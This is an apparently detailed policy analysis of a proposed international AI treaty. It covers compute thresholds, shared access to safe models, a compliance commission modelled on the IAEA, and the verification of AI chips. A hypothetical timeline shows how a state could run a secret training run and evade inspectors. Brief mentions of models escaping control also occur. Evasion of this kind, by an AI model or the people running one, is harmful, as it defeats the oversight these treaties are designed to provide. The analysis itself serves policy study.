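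Access to safe models is most likely to influence countries that could build advanced models but don't yet have good ones. Keeping them out of the race would be useful, because each new developer makes a treaty harder to negotiate and monitor. But access would do little to slow the race between the leading countries.

### The nuclear bargain

The letter's organizers compared their treaty to nuclear non-proliferation, and access to safe models closely resembles one part of that system. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member keeps an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular attention to developing countries. These terms helped persuade countries without nuclear weapons to give up the option of building them.

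Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries much more than the letter does. Under the treaty, a country can build and run its own reactors and train its own engineers. Using an API is more like buying electricity from someone else's reactor, because the user gets the benefits but learns little about how to produce them, and can lose access suddenly.

This generosity also makes the nuclear bargain more dangerous. The equipment that enriches uranium for a power plant can enrich it further for a bomb, and Iran has long argued that Article IV gives it the right to enrich. A country that uses an AI model only through an API doesn't acquire the model, so it can't remove the safeguards or move it to a secret military site. The narrower promise of API access is probably right for a technology that anyone can copy, but it will also persuade fewer governments.

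Nuclear diplomats have also had to deal with the fear of a cutoff. A country that relies on foreign reactor fuel may want to make its own in case a supplier refuses to sell. In 2017 the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for this reason. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fuel one large reactor, and the agency can sell it to members in good standing if their normal supply fails. An AI treaty could similarly keep an approved model on computers in several countries, under the control of an international body. The joint laboratory would be a natural place for it. Members who helped to run the laboratory would have less reason to fear a cutoff than customers of a foreign company, but the letter doesn't connect the laboratory with access to safe models.

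A later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers less than Article IV. It would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, which reassures users that they won't lose what they already have but gives nothing new to countries with very little access. In their draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil point to an earlier proposal by Hausenloy and others that could spread the benefits of safe AI around the world while holding back the most dangerous development until experts and policymakers are confident it can be done safely.

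### Who sets the limits

The signatories want the capabilities of these models "held within estimated safe limits". The provider, a national safety institute, the joint laboratory or the compliance commission could estimate those limits. Providers know their models best, but they earn more when the limits are loose. A national institute would be judging its own country's companies, so their foreign competitors might not trust the result. A joint laboratory with members from several rival powers would be more credible, as long as it didn't sell models itself.

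The tools for judging whether a model is safe are poor. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's results a lot, and that Britain's AI Security Institute says evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer questions about making a weapon is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them doesn't necessarily help anyone make one. A cautious regulator would therefore ban some harmless abilities.

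Stricter limits on the models also make access to them less valuable. In the example above, the country stays out of the race only while access brings it benefits worth more than 5. If strict limits reduced those benefits from 7 to 4, the country would build its own model. APIs would give fewer dangerous answers, but there would be one more developer. The best way to prevent this is to restrict particular dangerous subjects, such as the design of pathogens, and leave the model otherwise as useful as possible. That would deal better with misuse than with loss of control, which is more closely tied to a model's general ability.

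A major advantage of APIs is that the provider can tighten the limits for every user on the same day an estimate turns out to be wrong.

### Who can cut off access

Users also worry about a company's control over access to its models, because the company can cut them off. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China, which it didn't officially serve. A company can do this for its own reasons or because its government tells it to, and nothing in the letter would prevent either.

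A treaty could set different rules for cutting off individual users and whole countries. Providers need the power to suspend an account at once if someone uses it to plan an attack. Cutting off a country is a political act, and members could reserve it for cases where an international body has found a serious breach of the treaty. Otherwise, a powerful state could threaten to withdraw access in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory, which would give other countries good reason to build their own models.

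If countries lost access to the safe models only for breaching the treaty, the threat of losing it would also help enforce the treaty. But that threat would be weakest against countries with large AI industries of their own, since they depend least on access.

### What openly released models do to the bargain

When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. The developer can't see how people use it, tighten its limits or take it back. Users can also train it further, which may remove its safeguards.

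For some countries, an open model serves the purpose of safe-model access even better than an API, since nobody can cut it off. Suppose the country in the example gets benefits worth 6 from a free open model. That is more than the 4 it would get from building a model from scratch, so it has less reason to race. But it would also get 6 from joining the treaty and paying for access, so it no longer gains anything by joining. Threatening to cut off its access would no longer be effective either.

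An open model can also make racing easier. If starting from the open model reduced the deduction for developing its own from 6 points to 3, building would be worth 7 to the country and become its best choice again. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the open model is and how much development effort it saves.

Juijn and colleagues suggest that the European laboratory build on open models, rather than duplicate them, if private companies keep releasing ones as good as the best closed models. They accept that future models may be too dangerous to release openly. This plan is sensible for a laboratory, but a treaty needs a rule on open release. If the treaty limits what models may do through an API while members allow the open release of stronger ones, the limits are pointless. The limit for open release should be lower, because nobody can correct a mistake afterward. Models such as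 DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are already on too many computers for any government to recall, so the rule could apply only to later models.

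## The compliance commission

Compute thresholds and guaranteed access to safe models are worth little if nobody can tell who is breaking the treaty. The signatories would leave this to "An international commission responsible for monitoring treaty compliance", and that one line, as Loppukilpailija posted it, is the whole fourth component. Such a body could have any of four functions:

- **Collecting declarations.** States report how many AI chips they have, where the chips are, and which large training runs their companies plan.
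- **Verification.** Inspectors check whether those declarations are correct and complete.
- **Judging breaches.** Someone decides whether a discrepancy is a clerical error, a dispute about wording or a violation.
- **Enforcement.** Someone makes the violator stop, or makes it pay.

"Monitoring" plausibly covers declarations and verification, but not judgment or penalties. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, divides the work among an agency that would set standards and monitor compliance, a council that would make the political decisions, and a separate mechanism that would settle disputes.

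Verification and enforcement can fail separately. If nobody acts on the violations inspectors find, the cheating continues even though every government knows who is responsible. When penalties are severe but inspectors miss most violations, a state may reasonably bet on not getting caught, and an innocent state may be punished because of a rumor. The agency that the letter's organizers chose as their model is much better at verification than at enforcement.

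### How the IAEA deals with a breach

The IAEA, to which the organizers compared the commission in the PRWeb release, has the following procedure for a country without nuclear weapons:

1. The country's own authorities measure the nuclear material that its facilities receive, produce, ship or lose, as described in NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from an American nonprofit.
2. The country declares its material and facilities to the IAEA.
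3. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Routine inspections can be unannounced, but the IAEA may make them only at "strategic points" through which it expects material to flow. If it finds a country's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere.
4. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's director general, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
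5. The Board votes, normally by simple majority. If it finds a breach, it must call on the country to correct it and must report the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.
6. If the country still doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and demand the return of equipment. The members can also suspend it from the agency by a two-thirds vote.
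7. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

The IAEA's Statute sets the rules for steps 4 to 6. Its penalties are mild, and a country that wants a bomb badly enough won't give it up to keep some technical assistance. Stronger penalties depend on the Security Council.

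Formal findings of non-compliance are rare. VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna, counted six in the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the most recent action against Iran, the procedure stalled for years while inspectors sought an explanation for traces of uranium at places Iran hadn't declared. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

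The Board didn't vote to report the breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against it and had joined Iran in denying that the vote was legal, according to *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* (Mint, 2026).

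Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 under a "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal, which was written so that a veto couldn't block it. But on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the UN experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions, although 11 Security Council members voted for it. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) adds that the Council had never approved any members for the panel. The sanctions committee didn't have a chair either, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

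Verification had also broken down. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but still couldn't enter the bombed sites in mid-November. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, but it doesn't know how much is left. The agency said in a November report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026).

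The inspectors in Iran found evidence of a breach, which is the part of the job the letter assigns to its commission. A long delay, a war and a deadlock followed. Iran has to rely on its allies' vetoes in the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the countries most able to break an AI treaty, have their own.

### An agency and a treaty are different requests

The IAEA is more than a decade older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though people often speak of the two as one system. States signed the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it began work in 1957.

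Under the Statute alone, the IAEA could inspect only projects that it assisted or that states asked it to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Each of these countries signs its own agreement with the agency, usually based on the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, that sets out what inspectors may do there. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, notes that the IAEA's mandate to verify "can be as wide or as limited as the parties agree".

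Governments could create an AI agency without agreeing to any limit on AI. In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Elders, a group of former world leaders, cited the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. They wanted the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating a new agency, because no existing one had the mandate and expertise.

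The letter's commission would be part of the treaty, so the better comparison is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention created to verify compliance with its own rules. Under this arrangement, inspectors know from the start which rules they're checking, but nobody can hire them until the whole treaty is in force.

An agency can start work before diplomats agree on thresholds. The IAEA's Statute needed only 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and it had them within nine months. An AI agency founded in the same way could count chips and test inspection methods in countries that invited it. It would have no right to enter a country that refused, and governments might use it as a reason not to negotiate a treaty. But giving inspection rights to an agency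 that already has competent staff would be easier than building one after a crisis.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because the two are so different. For a compliance commission, the most important difference is in what inspectors can measure. Uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, whereas a training run leaves a file, some records that the developer can delete, and chips that look the same as before. The commission would therefore need to monitor the chips while they are running.

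### What inspectors would have to check

Scher and colleagues divide the job into finding the AI chips that already exist, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and monitoring how all of them are used. A commission would need an inventory of chips, regular reports from data centers, the right to inspect those centers, and some way to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work. The methods for counting hardware are much more developed than those for checking its use.

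| Question | Usable in 2026 | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips? | Sales and customs records, serial numbers, physical counts | A chip identity and location that a hostile government can't fake |
| Is there a hidden data center? | Satellite images, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers | Reliable detection of sites with a few dozen or a few hundred chips |
| Are declared chips training a model? | Operators' logs, interviews, inspections on site | Automatic checks that rivals trust and that reveal nothing else |
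| How much compute did a model take? | The developer's own records | Proof that those records are true and complete |

New chips are the easiest to track because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track because they have passed through resellers and smugglers, and owners who plan to break the treaty won't report them. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies search for these chips and then consolidate them in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

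A chip can provide some evidence of its own location. A trusted server sends it a request, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 km from the server. Nvidia had developed similar optional software by the end of 2025. This may help an American company catch smugglers, but China is unlikely to accept it as proof of where American chips are, and the method doesn't show what a chip is calculating.

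Inspectors can check how declared chips are used by looking at the data traffic between them. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data after every step, whereas chips answering customers' questions can work in small, separate groups. An inspector could measure the traffic between groups without reading it. Reinforcement learning weakens this test because much of it consists of generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

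The best idea for checking a declared training run is to repeat small parts of it. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out a version of this in 2023. A developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and checks whether the results match the saved copies. If the developer has falsified 10% of the intervals and the inspector checks 30, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

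But large clusters don't repeat their arithmetic exactly, because tiny rounding differences build up, so inspectors must allow for some mismatch without leaving room for cheating. The developer also has to give inspectors access to its model and data. The method can only confirm records that someone hands over, so it doesn't detect a second, secret run on undeclared chips.

Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear material that countries declared, and it missed a secret weapons program that Iraq ran at undeclared sites. After the Gulf War exposed the program, the agency's Board reaffirmed that inspectors had to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The IAEA has put its core group of inspectors at around 275, for 190 states, which is too few to do this without help. An AI commission would depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, so Scher and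 colleagues' draft supports separate verification efforts by the United States and China. The letter doesn't provide for the use of foreign intelligence.

### How many chips a violator needs

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Bilge's group launched the letter, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Over 90 days, one chip contributes:

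4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing a threshold by this number gives how many chips a violator would need to reach that threshold in 90 days. The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of server and cooling power.

| Threshold | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
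| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 | 45 kilowatts |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts |

Verification quickly becomes harder as the threshold falls. A site with 32,000 chips needs a large building and a power grid connection that many people will know about, while 32 chips fit in four servers, which an ordinary office building could house.

Random checks are also likely to miss small diversions. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and inspectors ask to see 100 of them, chosen at random. If the government has secretly moved 3,200 of the declared chips elsewhere, the inspectors have a 96% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If it has moved only 32, their chance is about 3%, and they would have to check about 9,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

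A violator willing to train for a year can reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about 800 chips, or 10²³ FLOP with the eight chips in a single server. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks takes about 21,000 chips, but the violator has to hide them for only a short time.

The IAEA also has to decide how much material matters and how quickly it must detect a diversion. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly enough nuclear material that someone might be able to build a bomb with it, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Its inspection goals include timeliness because discovering a diversion after the bomb is finished is of little use. An AI commission could define a significant number of chips in the same way, and would have to inspect more often than every 90 days to interrupt a 90-day training run.

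But the number of chips a violator needs would fall over time, while the 8 kg figure for plutonium has stayed the same for decades. If the treaty lowered a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of three each year, a violator would need only about 120 H100s after three years, and fewer of any newer, faster chip. The reductions are meant to hold capability constant, so the 120-chip run would be about as dangerous as the 3,200-chip run had been. The falling threshold in the letter's first component would therefore make the commission's job steadily harder.

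Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because advanced AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Frontier development does take that many, but their ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, or 320 chips, and their monitoring at 10²², or three chips. Their plan makes sense only with the rest of their agreement, which would keep nearly all chips in monitored facilities. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's TAISC would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for its joint laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil's treaty sets its limit at 10²¹. A single chip would pass that lower limit in a month, and no inspectorate could reliably detect it.

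A treaty that starts with a high compute threshold is easier to verify, but it permits more dangerous models. Governments could reduce this conflict by bringing chips under supervision before lowering the threshold. They can't remove it, because better algorithms will keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model, even if inspectors aren't ready to verify a lower threshold.

### A breach by a major power

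Suppose the treaty bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of its most powerful members secretly begins a 90-day run slightly over the limit, on 3,500 chips at a military base. The letter makes the commission responsible for monitoring but specifies none of the steps it would need to take in this case.

1. **Day 20: suspicion.** A rival's satellite photographs new cooling equipment at the base, and the rival's government tells the commission. The letter has no rule on whether the commission may use such evidence, which could be mistaken or fabricated.
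2. **Day 30: questions.** The commission asks for an explanation. Three weeks later the accused government replies that the computers forecast the weather. The letter sets no duty to answer and no deadline.
3. **Day 60: a request to inspect.** The government refuses, citing national security. Since the letter doesn't mention inspections, it also doesn't establish whether a state may refuse one.
4. **Day 90: the run ends.** The developer copies the finished model to another site and clears the machines. Nothing in the letter would let the commission order a halt while it investigates.
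5. **Day 120: judgment.** The commission has photographs, a refusal and no model. The letter doesn't identify who decides, by what majority, or whether the accused state gets a vote.
6. **Day 150: an order to comply.** If the members find a breach, they have to say what would put it right. They could demand that the state delete the model, but they couldn't confirm that it had deleted every copy. The letter has no remedy for a model that already exists.
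7. **After that: consequences.** If the members refer the case to the Security Council, the violator vetoes any action. The letter doesn't provide for a referral, a penalty or any other route.

This timetable is optimistic. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months just to get from its finding on Iran to a referral, enough time for five such training runs in a row.

Judgment is probably the hardest of these steps, because a refusal to cooperate doesn't prove that a state carried out a forbidden training run. In June 2025 the Board found that the director general's "inability to provide assurance" about Iran's program was itself a matter for the Security Council, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). An AI treaty could follow this precedent and treat an unexplained refusal as a breach. The accused state would then have to open the site or accept the consequences,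 and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what happened inside.

Credible monitoring would have some value even without formal enforcement. The Soviet-American arms treaties had no court and no schedule of penalties. Each side complied partly because it knew the other would detect serious cheating and could respond in kind. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and withdrew from it in 2019. If a country violated an AI treaty, its rival could resume its own large training runs, and the rival's allies could stop selling chips to the violator. A major power that values the restraint of others might comply to avoid this.

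This deterrent fails if a single violation could give the violator a decisive advantage, or if the model escapes control. It also doesn't help smaller members, which can't respond to a breach with a training run of their own. Some later draft treaties add explicit penalties.

### Sovereignty, secrets and military sites

#### Foreign inspectors on national territory

Governments dislike giving foreign inspectors a right to enter, so the IAEA has had to make many concessions. Its Statute requires it to act with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". A country's officials may accompany inspectors, provided this doesn't delay the inspectors. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a country can also reject an individual inspector, although repeated refusals go to the agency's Board of Governors.

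The usual reply to the sovereignty objection is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to a treaty, and that almost every country has accepted nuclear inspections. This reply is good in general but weaker for the countries an AI treaty most needs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of members without nuclear weapons, which excludes the United States and China, the two countries an AI commission would have to inspect most thoroughly.

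The New START treaty is a better precedent for this than the IAEA. It let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020. Both sides agreed because each got the same access.

Iran's experience may also make governments more reluctant to cooperate with inspectors. The bombing began one day after the Board's finding, and Iran's envoy cited this timing in September 2026 when he warned Western countries against turning the IAEA into a tool of war. A government that fears an attack will hesitate to tell inspectors exactly where its data centers are. An AI treaty could reduce this fear by prohibiting attacks on declared sites, at least while the commission has access to them.

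#### Trade secrets

A developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector from a rival country might understand them at a glance. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, but that rule is hard to enforce once an inspector has memorized an idea and returned home. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk that verification could leak sensitive information as a drawback of their agreement.

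The most practical protection is to keep inspectors away from secrets they don't need. To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors need to know how many operations a company used, but mostly not what the operations were for. They could count chips, read electricity meters and measure network traffic without seeing any code. If they had to examine a training run more closely, they could use a computer that never leaves the building and reports only whether the run passed. But both sides would have to trust that computer, and nobody has yet built one that American and Chinese security agencies would both accept. The preamble to Miotti and Wasil's draft supports research on "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring", which are still at the research stage.

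*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to reduce the need for intrusive checks. States would design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. An agent asked to help with a forbidden training run would refuse. This might stop officials from using AI to cheat, but other governments would still want to verify that a state was using such agents and hadn't kept others in reserve that would ignore the treaty, and that check could be as intrusive as the ones it replaced.

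#### Military data centers

Nuclear inspections leave a gap for military uses. Inspection agreements with non-nuclear states cover material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", according to the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), and a country may take material out of inspection to fuel submarines. This gap is now in dispute because Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that China told the IAEA the agency's current system can't effectively safeguard the reactors.

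The same exemption would ruin an AI treaty, because the chips at a military base can train any model that civilian chips can. But no major power is likely to show inspectors everything its armed forces do with computers.

As a compromise, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including military sites, but lets the host cover sensitive equipment and switch off its screens as long as the host still addresses the suspicion. No member used this right in the convention's first quarter century, so it remains untested.

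Another option is to give each country a small allowance of chips that nobody inspects. An allowance of 300 H100s would be fairly safe with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the chips would need more than two and a half years to reach it. They would reach a threshold of 10²³ FLOP in ten days. Armed forces would certainly ask for more chips, and inspectors would have to make sure that the allowance didn't grow.

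## How specific and enforceable the proposals were

International agreements range from loose declarations of principle to detailed treaties with their own courts. To compare them, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three dimensions:

- **Obligation:** how firmly an agreement binds states under international law.
- **Precision:** how clearly its rules define what states must, may or may not do.
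- **Delegation:** how much authority states give to third parties, such as courts and agencies, to apply the rules, interpret them, settle disputes and perhaps make new ones.

An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western and Communist governments made moderately precise promises about borders, security and human rights, but explicitly ruled out any legal obligation.

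Precision matters more in an international agreement than in a national law. A national law can forbid reckless driving without defining it because a court can decide what counts as reckless. Most international agreements have no such court, so each government interprets vague rules for itself, often in its own favor.

The three dimensions don't measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. A treaty could be binding, precise and supervised by a court, and still permit almost everything. Abbott and colleagues also don't require enforcement by a central power, because hardly any international institution has one. Judging enforceability therefore also requires asking what happens to a state that breaks the rules. Enforcement seems to matter a good deal. Scholefield and colleagues cite Steven Hoffman and others, who found in 2022 that treaties have worked better when they deal with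 trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

### The four components as treaty law

The letter creates no obligation because private individuals can't bind states. It's fairer to judge the treaty that would result if diplomats copied the four components, as Loppukilpailija posted them, into a legal text and added nothing. That treaty would be binding because the signatories asked for ratification. Its components differ in how precise they are and how much authority they delegate.

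The **compute thresholds** component is the most precise of the four. It specifies what to measure (training compute), what the threshold applies to (any single model) and which direction it should move (down). But a treaty could satisfy it by requiring developers to send a one-page notice before training above 10²⁶ FLOP and lowering that number by 1% every ten years. A worldwide ban on all training above 10²¹ FLOP, a threshold 100,000 times lower, would also satisfy it. Because the wording allows both, a government would have very little idea of what it was signing. The component also delegates no authority, because it includes a procedure for lowering the threshold but doesn't name anyone to run it.

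Founding the joint laboratory would be a modest form of delegation, because the laboratory would do research, not interpret the treaty or settle disputes. The component places almost no obligation on states. It doesn't require them to pay for the laboratory, send researchers, share their own results or give up competing projects, so a government could ratify the treaty and ignore the laboratory without being in breach.

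The proposal to "Enable access" to safe models doesn't specify whether states or companies would have the legal duty to provide it, to whom, or at what price. Like a ban on reckless driving, the phrase "estimated safe limits" sets a standard that requires case-by-case judgment, but there is no agreed body to apply it. Abbott and colleagues point out that many provisions in existing treaties are also so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. They quote the labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards".

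The compliance commission is the clearest delegation among the components, with one body assigned one task, monitoring. But the commission can't do this task well unless the other components are precise. An inspector who finds a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't report a breach if the treaty doesn't establish whether a run of that size is allowed. The component also doesn't provide for any consequence. Other people were already working on that problem in 2023. A proposal by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would have an international organization certify that states meet AI safety standards, and would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that refused to take part could then lose customers without a vote in the UN Security Council.

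Together, the components describe a treaty with high obligation, low precision and low delegation. Abbott and colleagues place the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in the same category. It bound its parties mostly to general aims and set up no institution with independent authority. The Montreal Protocol added precise limits two years later. Lawyers call this type of treaty a framework convention. States first accept broad duties, then fill in the details through later protocols. The UN climate convention works the same way.

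A vague first treaty can be useful if its drafters plan for the agreements that will follow. Two legal scholars, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, recommend that a framework convention on AI list its future protocols, set a timeline for negotiating each, and establish from the start how to verify compliance. The letter offers a rough list of subjects but no timeline.

A treaty can also make up for weakness on one dimension with strength on another. American antitrust law bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", an extremely vague phrase, but it works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what the words mean. The Soviet-American arms control treaties delegated very little authority, but their rules were so precise that each side could judge the other's compliance for itself.

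The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is closer to the antitrust model. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and examine models above it. Governments would have to pause development of any model that an institute found to pose an unacceptable risk. This could work well among allies. The United States and China would be much less likely to accept a foreign institute's verdict on their best models, so a treaty between them needs precise rules more than it needs a powerful agency, and the letter offers neither.

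### TAISC, the draft behind the letter

Bilge's draft treaty, TAISC, is far more specific. Scholefield and colleagues report that it would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from developing models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would research AI safety and "the alignment problem", that is, how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The treaty would also establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

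Under these rules, a company that reaches the lower threshold must stop, no matter how safe it can show its model to be. The letter's first component leaves this unspecified. TAISC also delegates much more authority than the letter does, since a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would be among the most powerful international institutions ever created.

Searches in October 2026 did not find the text of TAISC, and Scholefield and colleagues don't report any provisions on breach, entry into force or withdrawal. The treaty's thresholds are specific, but it's impossible to judge from their account how enforceable the whole treaty would be.

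The earlier version on Manifund was even stricter. It would also have dismantled large clusters of AI chips, which would have made the treaty much easier to enforce. A data center with 32,000 H100 chips could reach TAISC's upper threshold in about 23 days, so other governments would have about three weeks to respond if a country left the treaty or cheated. If all such clusters and the factories that supply them were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, according to Scher and colleagues.

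But people also use those clusters to run existing models, so a treaty that dismantled them would leave much less hardware for the letter's promised access to safe models. Scholefield and colleagues don't mention dismantling in their review, so Bilge may have dropped the idea.

#### The missing forecasts

According to the Manifund page, anyone who sent an email could get the treaty, along with Samotsvety's forecasts of the effects of the treaty and of a six-month pause. Searches in October 2026 didn't find the forecast results either.

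This is a pity, because the forecasts could have shown whether a group with a good record expected the treaty to reduce the danger, and by how much. They would not have proved that it would, but a published estimate gives critics something to disagree with. The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute published a similar exercise in 2023, *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, in which professional forecasters and subject experts tried to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

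Conditional forecasts also need a specific policy. A forecaster can estimate how the world would change if only one laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, but not how it would change under "thresholds" that might mean a notification or a ban. Bilge's group could therefore use its own methods to test TAISC, but not the treaty outlined in the letter.

### What TAISC would forbid today

TAISC's two numbers divide AI models into three groups:

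| Training compute | Who may train the model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Anyone | A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²² FLOP) |
| 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only the joint laboratory | GPT-3, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |
| Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody | Llama 3.1 405B and the largest recent models |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put the largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, four times the upper threshold and a thousand times the lower one. Developers seldom publish the training compute of their leading models, but today's best models would almost certainly be forbidden.

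Repeating OpenAI's 2020 training run for GPT-3 would exceed the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP by a factor of three. Training Llama 3 8B, which runs on a good laptop, would exceed it by a factor of seven. A training run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. Many universities and small companies can afford this, and TAISC would stop them from training models that most experts consider harmless. Even PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

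Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Bilge probably chose the upper threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be just above the best model of 2023. This would have kept the largest training runs at roughly their existing size, but more efficient algorithms would still have allowed a good deal of progress. If algorithms get three times more efficient each year, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 is worth about as much as 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP was in late 2023, so the joint laboratory could now train models far more capable than GPT-4 without breaking the rule.

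Lowering both thresholds by a factor of three each year, as the letter's procedure would suggest, would have prevented this. After three years, the upper threshold would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training gpt-oss-120B took more than five times that amount, so even the joint laboratory could not train a new model with as much compute. The lower threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can reach in three and a half months.

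TAISC's thresholds therefore permit dangerous progress if they stay where they are, and become impossible to enforce if they fall quickly. Readers can see this serious problem only because TAISC specifies numbers. A government considering the letter could not do the same arithmetic, and would discover the problem only after negotiations had begun.

### Four texts compared

| | The letter (October 2023) | TAISC (2023) | Miotti and Wasil (November 2023) | Scher and colleagues (November 2025) |
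|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | No numbers; to fall over time | 10²³ FLOP and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP, prohibition above 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP, prohibition above 10²⁴ |
| **Who may exceed them** | Not specified | The joint laboratory may exceed the lower one; nobody may exceed the upper one | Developers with adequate safeguards may exceed the lower one; nobody may exceed the upper one | Approved developers may exceed the lower one; only special exemptions allow more than the upper one |
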